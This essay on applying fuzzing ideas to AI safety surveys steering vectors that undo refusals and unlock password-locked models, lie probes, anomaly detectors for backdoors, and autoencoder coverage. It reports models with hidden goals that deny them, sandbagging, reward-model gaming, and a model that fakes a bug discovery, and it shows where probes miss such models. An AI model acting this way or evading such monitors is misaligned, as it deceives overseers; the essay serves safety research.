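AFL keeps any input that does something new, however small the consequences. MELBO searches for vectors with large consequences, and step 5 adds novelty by preventing it from finding the same vector twice. MELBO also follows a gradient, so it doesn't have to find a vector by chance in 3,584 dimensions.

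The choice of prompts influences what the search finds. Given harmful requests, it tends to find vectors that stop the model from refusing. Given maths problems and a password-locked model, it can find vectors that improve the answers. A later, faster version found a vector that raised a locked model's score on hard maths problems from 3% to 23%. Someone who did not suspect that the model was hiding mathematical ability might not have chosen maths problems.

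### Four attempts to bring out hidden answers

Experiments in 2025 compared random noise with MELBO, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added vectors at the seventh of the model's 28 layers and sampled many answers for each vector (64 in the first test below).

In that test, the model saw several solved examples in which a small square marked the correct option, then answered a multiple-choice maths question in which the square marked a wrong one. The model usually chose the marked option and, when asked why, usually didn't mention the square. Both random noise and MELBO vectors made it mention the square more often, and MELBO did so more efficiently. In a control version without the squares, none of the answers mentioned them, so the vectors were not simply making the model talk about squares.

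In another test, the user posed as a four-year-old asking how Santa makes presents, and answers containing the word "fiction" counted as truthful. Noise and MELBO again raised the number of truthful answers. In a third test, the prompt instructed the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. The vectors had a large effect when the model had to answer immediately. They helped only moderately when it could reason step by step, though in that case it often ignored the instruction anyway.

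The hardest test used only random noise, on a password-locked model given 32 competition problems. Noise brought no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled tokens in proportion to their probability, the best of 100 noise vectors brought a small improvement, but this is weak evidence that noise helped. If a locked model had one try at each problem and a 10% chance of solving it whatever the noise, the best of 100 vectors would typically solve about 8 of the 32 (25%) by luck alone.

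The experimenter then trained the model on the rare correct answers it had produced under noise. This should work even if correct answers are very rare, as long as someone can tell which ones they are. The training never really helped, whatever the layer and amount of noise.

Noise and MELBO gave some signal, but they seldom recovered a hidden behaviour completely, and they did worst on behaviours that take many tokens, such as solving a long problem. The experimenter still thought the approach promising, because people had tried only a few of the possible methods.

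All four tests had a known answer, which was the word for the mark, the word "fiction" or the solution to a maths problem. They show that changing activations can bring out something that a model was not going to write, which is the search half of fuzzing. They do not show whether a strange output under noise is a sign of danger when nobody knows what the model might be hiding.

### Cataloguing features

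Sparse autoencoders let people search a model without disturbing it, because they can read or search the labels that a language model writes for the features. Researchers choose the number of features, such as 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B, before training, so it is not a count of the concepts in the model. A larger number leaves room for rarer and more specific features.

Labelling already costs little, and researchers are reducing the amount of text it requires. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that first scans the model's whole vocabulary in short contexts and scans more text only if needed. Five of 100 features needed a further scan. For someone studying a single feature, the method needs 87.4% less model input on average. It seems likely to struggle with features that respond only to longer passages. Such features do exist, since Paulo and colleagues found fewer silent features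 when they used longer passages.

Reading the labels is harder to automate. At five seconds each, 131,000 labels would take a person about 180 hours to read, for one layer of one model. A fuzzer doesn't report the millions of runs in which nothing happened, but a catalogue has an entry for everything and isn't sorted by danger. Readers can search it for words like "deception", but then they are again working from a list of things to look for. The labels may also be unreliable.

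### Which features a sample of text has reached

Features offer a natural replacement for edges. A text covers a feature if it makes the feature active, and a test suite's coverage is the share of features that at least one text activates:

$$\text{feature coverage} = \frac{|\{i \in F : g_i(x) > \delta \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|F|}.$$

Here *F* is a set of features, *g*ᵢ(*x*) is how active feature *i* is on text *x*, and *δ* is a small threshold. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage this way and uses it to generate varied data for a task. It presents this measure as exact and clustering the activations as only an approximation. The measure is exact because coverage is defined by the features of one particular autoencoder, so a different autoencoder for the same model would give a different figure.

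Feature coverage meets the three requirements of Kim and colleagues. Adding a text can't lower it, the order of the texts doesn't matter, and it can't exceed 100%. A fuzzer could keep every text that activates a feature for the first time, as AFL keeps a file that makes the program take a new edge.

In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features in several autoencoders at a model's first layer. Coverage was lower at deeper layers with similar numbers of prompts. Some features there may respond only to rare inputs, and others may be "dead", meaning they never respond to anything. A tester can't easily tell these apart, because neither kind has activated during testing.

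The same work drops any feature that fewer than 20 prompts activate, because that is too little evidence to say what the feature represents. This is sensible for labelling but awkward for a search for hidden behaviour. A feature that matters only in an unusual situation, such as when the model has found a way to avoid supervision, might activate on few or none of the prompts in an ordinary sample.

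### What the autoencoder leaves out

Feature coverage counts only the features in the dictionary. The autoencoder also fails to reproduce part of the activations, and whatever is in that part has no feature and no label. If *x̂* is the autoencoder's approximation of an activation *x*, and *x̄* is the average activation, the usual measure of this remainder is

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

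For example, suppose the average is zero, the activation is (6, 8) and the approximation is (6, 6). The error is then (0, 2). Its squared length is 4 and the activation's is 100, so 4% is unexplained.

Subtracting the unexplained share from 100% gives a poor measure of coverage. The figure would be bounded and independent of order, but it could fall as the search went on. Suppose the autoencoder leaves 20% unexplained on everyday text and 60% on legal contracts. A researcher who tests only everyday text would report 80% coverage. Adding an equal amount of contracts would lower the figure to about 60%, even though the search had become more thorough. The unexplained share also doesn't measure how much anyone has examined, because it is the same whether a researcher has read every label or none.

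The part of a network's activity that an autoencoder fails to capture is best read as a limit on what its catalogue of features can show. OSS-Fuzz had a comparable gap with Poppler, whose build left out libraries such as DjVuLibre. The coverage figure measured only the code in the build, so it didn't reveal the omission. An autoencoder at least comes with an estimate of how much it misses, though the estimate doesn't identify what is missing.

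The estimate measures only the size of the unexplained remainder, and a small remainder can still hold something important. Suppose a direction in the activations appears in one token in a million and makes up 1% of the squared length there. It contributes about one part in 100 million to the total, so the unexplained share would be almost the same whether or not the dictionary included it. An autoencoder is trained mainly to reduce this kind of error, so training puts almost no pressure on it to learn a feature for such a direction.

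Autoencoders can lose concepts that the original activations contain. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the lists of numbers that a network called AlphaEarth produces to describe places on the Earth's surface. It tests 159 known classes of place and counts a class as covered if at least one feature separates it from the rest with a score of 0.60 or more, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original numbers covered 151 classes, while the autoencoders covered between 111 and 146, even though each had far more features than the network has numbers per place.

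This test needed a list of 159 classes. The network doesn't process language, so the losses could be larger or smaller in a language model. But the test was easy to pass, and every autoencoder still missed classes that could be detected from the original activations. If the same happens in language models, a researcher who reads an entire catalogue and finds nothing alarming may have missed something that was present in the activations.

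## Signals of danger that need no list of dangers

A program that writes past the end of a buffer is almost certainly faulty, whatever the program is for. The equivalent for AI models would be an internal state that is wrong in every model. Invalid numbers, which TensorFuzz checked for, come close, but they reveal only broken arithmetic. States that sound more sinister aren't wrong in themselves, because a feature that represents deception, for example, should be active when a model summarises a detective story or warns somebody about a scam.

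Researchers have worked on several broader signals, mostly without fuzzing in mind. The table shows whether five of them have the four properties that make a crash useful to a fuzzer.

| Signal | Holds across inputs | Needs no knowledge of the model's purpose | A machine can check it | Rarely raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't repeat a token | Yes | Yes, for language models | Yes | Yes, with a strict threshold |
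| The model writes strange text under noise | Yes | No | Only with a judge | No |
| The model's statement conflicts with its activations | In principle | In principle | Only with a trained detector | No |
| The answer has an unusual internal cause | Yes | Partly (it needs trusted examples) | Yes | No |
| Two versions or settings give different answers | Only where they should agree | No | Often | It depends on the pair |

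The repetition test is the most like a crash, but the faults it finds have little to do with dangerous cognition.

### Tokens that a model can't repeat

A language model begins by converting each token of its input into an embedding, a list of numbers it stores for that token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, grouped the embeddings of the GPT models' 50,257 tokens into clusters. They expected the token nearest the middle of each cluster to be related to the words in it. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up there, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

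The researchers found little explanation of the strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT about them and found that it couldn't repeat them. It returned "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". An older GPT-3 model's replies included claims not to have heard, unrelated words spelled out, and insults ("You're a jerk"). For some tokens, the model also gave different answers to the same prompt, even though the researchers had set it to always choose the most likely next token.

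They then searched deliberately for what they had first found by accident. They asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token and used pattern matching to discard the ones it got right, which left a few thousand. Asking ChatGPT to repeat those in lists of 50 narrowed the set to 374. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

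The likely cause is that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, learned its vocabulary from different text than the model was trained on. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members' usernames probably appeared often enough to become tokens, but most of those comments seem to have been left out of the model's training data. One commenter suggested "fuzzing" models to find such strings systematically, but added that coverage doesn't carry over easily to neural networks.

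Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search for these tokens, often called glitch tokens. Many models use one set of embeddings to read tokens and another to predict them. In such a model, the reading embedding of a token that never appears in training stays at its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so its length is a good indicator. Other models use the same embeddings for both jobs. Training pushes the embeddings of tokens that are never the right prediction in a common direction, so the researchers averaged the embeddings of some tokens that they knew to be unused. If *u* is this average and *e* is the embedding of another token, they ranked the token by

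$$1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert},$$

which is 0 if *e* points the same way as *u* and 1 if the two are at right angles. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that should make a model repeat them, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
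|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX probably does so well because its makers built its tokenizer from the same data they used to train the model.

To measure how many failures they missed by testing only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, the researchers also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 (92%) were in the most suspicious 2%. About one in six tokens in that group failed, against one in 3,000 elsewhere. As in partition testing, the shortcut worked because the researchers could predict where failures were likely, in this case from the embeddings.

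The search and the oracle are separate here, as they are in fuzzing. The search uses the embeddings to pick candidate tokens, and the repetition test is the oracle that checks them. Strictly speaking, this is a specified oracle, but specifying it takes no extra work because the prompt already contains the text the model should write.

Land and Bartolo warn that glitch tokens can break applications and may help people get around a model's safeguards. These faults are real, but they show up because the model has stopped working properly. A model with a hidden aim could still repeat every word correctly. The repetition test is therefore likely to miss almost all dangerous cognition, just as checking only for crashes misses almost all wrongly calculated averages.

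### Strange text under noise

A model with noise added to its activations might write that it wants to escape its developers' control. The noise may have exposed a real aim, or this may be just one of many strange things the model writes under noise. The researcher who ran the four experiments on hidden answers admits that one can't tell which from the text.

When a fuzzer feeds files to a program, a crash reveals a fault, because a well-written program should cope with any file. If the fuzzer instead overwrote random parts of the program's memory during a run, even a correct program would sometimes crash, and the crash would reveal nothing about the code. Adding noise to a model's activations is closer to overwriting memory. Nobody trained the model to stay sensible when its activations change at random, so nonsense output isn't a fault.

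How much the alarming text should worry anyone depends on how often a harmless model would write it too. In Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{misaligned})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

Suppose the chance that the model is misaligned was 1% before the test. If misaligned models write such a text in 4 of 1,000 samples under noise and harmless models do so in 2 of 1,000, seeing one raises the chance to about 2%. If harmless models write one in only 4 of 100,000 samples, seeing one raises the chance to about 50%.

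The small-square experiment had a control version that could be used to estimate the second rate. A control for misalignment would have to be a model known to have no hidden aims. A model too weak to scheme might serve as a rough substitute, though it might react differently to noise.

The same researcher proposes to train against the text anyway. The developers would keep the noise in place and train the model to make the alarming statement less likely. The researcher hopes that training will affect the two cases differently even if people can't tell them apart, because it adjusts whichever weights produced the statement. If a real aim was behind the statement, the training might weaken that aim.

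This is similar to latent adversarial training, in which developers look for changes to the activations that bring out a particular bad behaviour and train the model to resist them. Under the proposal, developers wouldn't need to know the behaviour beforehand. The researcher suggests testing the idea on backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has trained a model to show in response to a particular trigger, to see whether training on the strange outputs removes a backdoor that noise brings out only rarely.

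Even if the proposal works, it doesn't supply an oracle, because somebody still has to decide which of the strange texts look bad enough to train against, and may well use a list of dangers to do it. Also, once a model has learned not to write alarming things under noise, the absence of such text is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Statements that conflict with activations

A more promising rule might be that a model should not state something that its own activations represent as false. This rule would apply equally to medicine and tax law, and it seems a tester could check it without knowing the right answer. The tester would need to read the activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations from examples with known labels.

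Probes can detect some things before a model writes them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On easy factual questions, a probe could predict the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could from the written reasoning, while the models went on writing as if they were still deliberating. On difficult science questions, the reasoning was more genuine. The models appeared to change their minds almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also changed a lot.

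Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, obtained a similar result for actions. They could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any of its reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction that encoded the decision reversed that decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often supported the new decision.

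These experiments are good evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, also from 2026, lists earlier evidence of this. Turpin and others found that models gave plausible explanations that left out the feature that had determined the answer, and Arcuschin and others found unfaithful reasoning even without trying to provoke it.

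However, such a mismatch is a poor sign of danger. A model that immediately identifies the capital of France and then writes three sentences of reasoning has wasted some computing time, but it isn't being deceptive. If the oracle raised an alarm whenever the activations contained an answer before the text did, it would raise many false alarms on easy questions.

A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has decided on one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe trained to predict the final answer measures when that answer becomes readable, not what the model is about to write. If nine out of ten questions on a topic have the answer "no", a probe could predict the answer with 90% accuracy just by recognising the topic, before the model had done any work on the question.

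To compare a statement with a belief, researchers also have to define what a model believes. They have tried several definitions:

- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a "default belief", the answer that the model gives consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the assistant was right.
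- *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a comparison of two prompts. The first contains some pressure that the researchers expect to make the model state a falsehood. The second is the same except that the pressure is gone. If the model very probably says the true thing in the second, it made the false statement knowingly.

Both definitions are useful for building tests, but they work best where people already know the truth. A search for unknown dangers would turn up statements that nobody can check, such as a model's claims about its own plans. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds that several different states of belief can produce the same behaviour, so observation may never show which one a model is in. Checking can also change the belief, because a model may come to believe something new if a researcher starts its answer with words that contain part of the answer.

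Role-play causes false alarms under these definitions. Under the default-belief definition, a model playing a character who thinks the Earth is flat counts as lying, because its answers contradict what it says as an ordinary assistant. The researchers chose this to test whether probes could recover the model's own view. Such alarms are unwanted in a safety monitor, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that earlier deception probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

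The oracle can also miss a danger completely. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes two models whose behaviour is equally hostile. The "Liar" internally represents its output as wrong, while the "Fanatic" has learned rationalisations for its output. The probes caught the Liar 96% of the time but mostly missed the Fanatic, because its activations contained no conflict to detect. The Fanatic's processing would still count as dangerous cognition, since it leads towards harm.

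Lies may also have no common pattern in the activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers two extremes. In the easiest case for a detector, the model has a deception feature that must activate whenever it lies. In the hardest, the system looks up stored responses, and studying how it stored some of the lies would not help predict the others. A tester who knew the correct answers could still catch the lies, but that would be using a specified oracle. Real models probably fall somewhere between the two extremes, and researchers don't know where.

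### Answers reached for an unusual reason

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed detecting when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with an AI that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows.) In every training example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief replaces it with a fake, the AI predicts the same picture, but for a different reason. ARC wants to detect the change of reason even though the output looks normal.

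In ARC's more abstract version, a function *f* measures some property of a model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. The researchers have a set of ordinary examples and an explanation of why *f* varies as it does on them. For a new input *x*\*, they ask how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the same explanation accounts for. An unusual input isn't necessarily an anomaly. What counts is whether the model handles the input in an unusual way, which it might do even with a perfectly ordinary one.

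ARC hoped this would catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction. During training, such a model always chooses to answer honestly, and its answers vary only because the facts do. Once it starts choosing false answers for strategic reasons, a different mechanism makes its answers vary. If a detector flagged the change, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it. But ARC conceded that it didn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation.

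Experiments have used rougher methods. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, trained "quirky" models that answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and used an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. A detector was given only activations from prompts naming Alice and had to recognise those from prompts naming Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes the early results as strong.

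Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They suspected that the detectors were simply noticing the name, so they used 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the researchers tested them on hard questions with other names. Many of the detectors measured how far an activation was from those of the trusted questions, relative to how much the trusted ones varied. If *μ*ᵢ is the average of the trusted activations in direction *i* and *σ*ᵢ is their typical spread, the distance is

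$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

when the directions are chosen so that they vary independently. An activation 5 units from the average in a direction with a spread of 10 adds little to the distance, while one 5 units away in a direction with a spread of 1 stands out.

They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous example a higher score than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages for four of the tasks were:

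| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama had learned to answer questions about city populations in Bob's way, yet the detectors did no better than chance on those questions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results on Llama discouraging. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, methods that examined a model's mechanisms, by estimating how much each part contributed to the answer, did not reliably beat methods that used only activations.

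One detector in Johnston and colleagues' study is especially close to feature coverage. It counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on the new question but had never been active on any trusted one. On Llama it scored 0.737 on average, about the same as the distance measure. But AFL uses novelty only to guide its search, while this detector treats novelty as a sign of danger, so it is likely to flag any harmless question about something new.

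Keenan, Leckie and Erfani got much better results by a different route, which Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe. It doesn't look at activations:

1. Collect a small set of trusted examples, which the model handles in the normal way.
2. Make many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original model.
3. After each change, measure the model's error on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, treat the model's original answer as the correct one.
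4. Calculate how closely the errors rise and fall together.

If *T* is the trusted set, *ℓ* is the error, *w* stands for the changed weights and *ŷ* is the original answer to *x*, the basic score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\ \ell(x,\hat{y};w)\big).$$

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but somebody has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears. A change that damages the wing detector raises the error on all ordinary aeroplanes but has little effect on the error for a picture with the checkerboard. The correlation between these errors is therefore low, and the method flags the picture.

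The researchers planted backdoors in small language models and compared their method with four detectors that read activations. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B after the longest training.

| What sets off the planted behaviour | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
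| A trigger in a model trained to hide it from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method achieves these impressive scores without using a description of the backdoor. But somebody planted each behaviour, and the researchers say that backdoors only stand in for natural anomalies. Their theory applies to mechanisms that can operate without disturbing the model's normal work. A backdoor has to work this way to stay hidden, but a harmful tendency that arose from ordinary training may be mixed up with everything else the model does.

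The method also relies on a trusted set, and the researchers point out that people have to trust the mechanisms behind those examples as well as the outputs. That is a large assumption for a model suspected of scheming. If the model behaved well on the trusted examples because that served its aim, and later does harm because that serves the same aim, it has arguably acted for its usual reason both times. ARC hoped that an honest answer and a strategic lie would still differ in their mechanisms. The backdoor experiments don't settle this, because a backdoored model has a harmless mechanism alongside the harmful one.

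The opposite error, a false alarm, seems likely too. Suppose a robber uses a drill that appeared in none of the training examples, and the AI finds a new way to stop him. The diamond is safe, but not quite for the same reason as before. Keenan and colleagues report that their method separates clean images from backdoored images, unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the classifier. They count this in its favour, as evidence that it isn't limited to backdoors. But an oracle of danger that worked this way would also flag some things that are only new.

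They suggest that users could set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the trusted examples exceed it. If a model produced a million ordinary outputs a day, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms, even if the kind of input didn't change. The researchers propose their method as a second stage, which checks whatever a monitor that needs less compute has already flagged. This would reduce the number of false alarms, but somebody would still need to decide which of the remaining anomalies were dangerous.

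ARC has considered a signal that doesn't depend on what is usual. If an AI guarding a diamond tampers with the cameras and somebody undoes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. If the AI defends the diamond honestly, undoing half of its actions may let a robber take it, but the cameras will still agree. A disagreement between cameras is wrong whatever the AI is for, so it resembles a crash more than the other signals in this group do. However, an honest AI could also produce this signal. If the robber could tamper with the cameras too, the AI would defend all of them, and undoing half of its actions would leave some undefended, so they would disagree. There's also no worked-out method for removing half of a real model's actions or plans.

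All these detectors work on an input that somebody has already found. ARC expects recognising an attack in progress to be far easier than examining a model at rest to find out whether it has a backdoor. The detectors could therefore help recognise the trigger if a search happens to reach it, but they don't replace the search.

### Comparing a model with itself

Testers can use derived oracles on models too. In metamorphic testing, for example, a tester could ask a model for the same code twice, changing only a note about whether anyone will review it. The quality of the code should not depend on the note. If the model adds a security vulnerability only when told that no one will review the code, the tester has found something alarming without knowing in advance what the vulnerability would look like.

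Choosing such changes is difficult because the tester has to decide which differences in behavior are legitimate, and that takes knowledge of the model's purpose. A model should answer a chemist and a four-year-old differently, and it may have good reasons to write more careful code for a hospital than for a game. The definition of a knowing falsehood in *Telling FIBS* works well because pressure on the speaker doesn't change the facts. Even with this definition, researchers have to guess which kinds of pressure would make the model state a falsehood.

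Random variation also causes false alarms. Suppose a model puts a vulnerability in 5% of its programs, whatever the note says, and a tester asks for 20 programs in each of two settings. Each setting has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of showing no vulnerability, so there is a 46% chance (2 × 0.36 × 0.64) that the model would seem to misbehave in only one setting. Testers can correct for this by taking more samples, but that makes each comparison slower, and a search needs many comparisons.

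A weak relation can also miss the fault. One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors asked the model a question again, this time suggesting a wrong answer with wording like "One answer is no", and measured how much the model's answer shifted. The reasoning was that a model using an unreliable rule might be easier to sway. The detector averaged 0.506 for Mistral, no better than guessing. This may be because a bad rule of thumb can give answers as stable as a good one's, just as the faulty image parser gave the same wrong average when a tester shuffled the pixels.

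Matching answers don't show that the model is reasoning the same way each time, either. Someone may give the same answer to two forms of a question because they recognise that it's the same question, or by coincidence. ARC uses this as an example of a distinction that a good anomaly detector should be able to draw. A model with a hidden aim could also give matching answers because it recognises both versions as tests and behaves well in both.

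Comparing a model with an earlier version resembles regression testing, except that developers train the new model to behave differently, so most differences will be intended or harmless. A change far from anything the developers were trying to teach would be a better candidate for investigation, but to recognise one they would need to know what the training was supposed to change. Comparing internals is harder still, because further training can change many activations without changing any behaviour that matters.

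Comparing a model with an earlier version also can't reveal a hidden aim that both versions have, just as Csmith can't find an error that all the compilers share. An earlier, weaker model may be less likely to have such an aim, which would make it a better reference than another copy of the current model. But it would also lack some of the new model's abilities, so testers would have to separate new abilities from new dangers.

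## Detectors and judges that are told what to look for

None of the signals in the previous section reveals danger in a neural network as reliably as a crash reveals a fault in a program. Researchers can do without such a signal if they search without specifying a target and then judge the results against a description of danger. The judge could be a probe trained on examples of deception, a person or language model that reads feature labels, or an activation explainer whose answers somebody assesses.

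### Probes trained on lies

Building and using a probe for lies takes five steps:

1. Collect transcripts and label each one as honest or a lie.
2. Run the model on every transcript and record its activations, for example at the last token of the answer.
3. Find a weight for each activation so that lies get high scores and honest answers get low ones.
4. Choose an alarm threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest answers exceed.
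5. Score new transcripts.

In the simplest kind of probe, the score for a list of activations *h* is

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. If *h* is (2, 1), *w* is (1.5, −1) and *b* is −1, then *w* · *h* + *b* is 1 and the score is 0.73.

The description of danger enters in step 1, which is also the hardest step, because whoever labels a transcript has to know what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* avoids this problem by training on falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone. For example, an assistant gives a false answer on purpose, and the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is a lie and "No" is honest, whichever model's activations the researchers later record. They built about three quarters of their 163,016 transcripts by adding questions like this to existing data. They estimate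 that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, treating another language model's judgement as correct.

They then tested the probes on lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone. They used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. One of them invents citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The true and false denials look the same. For each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

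The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last, which hides its ability in maths. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal until it sees itself act on one. The AUROC on this model rose to 93% when they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation.

A more worrying gap appears in the model that the researchers trained themselves. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but it behaves normally for free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found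 almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

As a simpler alternative to the probe, the researchers compared the probability that the model gave to admitting a falsehood with the probability that it gave to denying it. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. On these models, reading the activations therefore added little to asking a question and comparing the probabilities of the answers.

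*Telling FIBS* conflicts with *Did you lie?*, which supplied seven of the eight models and found probes ineffective on them. *Telling FIBS* used a larger training set and more flexible probes, which may explain the difference. In a separate test, the new probes kept improving as the training set grew to 153,000 transcripts.

The probes also did well on behaviour that nobody had planted for the test. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On 90 questions about such subjects, every kind of probe reached an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. Another language model decided which answers were false.

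The researchers do not try to detect true but misleading statements, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, which would make the description of danger longer and more specific.

### Reading the labels of features

A person or a language model can judge an autoencoder's features by comparing each feature's label with a description of danger, such as "deceiving people or avoiding supervision". The judge never sees the activations, so it can miss a dangerous feature whose label is wrong.

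*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a feature in an Anthropic model that appears to detect fabricated content, since it responded to hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The texts that activated it most strongly were about bismuth absorbing neutrons, a conference in Tallinn and a measurement of how fast the universe is expanding. Someone looking for dangers could reasonably have labelled it "technical exposition" and would have moved on. The feature was also active when the model read a test scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model remarked that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

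They corrected the label with a method called the Jacobian lens, which needs no example texts. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and they average the result over a thousand texts. If *J* is this average and *W* is the table of numbers that the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token, then the lens turns an activation *h* into

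$$\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J h)\big).$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation inclines the model to say it, now or later. The top tokens for the direction of the supposed "technical exposition" feature included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares what the lens shows to the small part of a brain's activity that a person can describe and control.

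Because the lens produces words, a list of words can act as the judge. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the ten highest-ranked at the start of its answer. The words appeared often in the model at three stages of its training and almost never in a normal model, although the requests did not suggest deceit. On requests unrelated to coding, they found no signal at any stage.

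They had similar success with a model trained to please flawed reward models (the models that grade answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" were regularly among its top 25 words, even when the user only asked for 17 times 23, and neither word appeared in a normal model. But the researchers knew what to look for. Most of the other top words at the start of an answer were ordinary, such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and someone without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" among them and suspect that it mattered.

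Gurnee and colleagues also read the lens's output by hand on transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the model fails to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decides to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" ranked high at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" ranked high at the verb "add", before the model had written any word for deceit.

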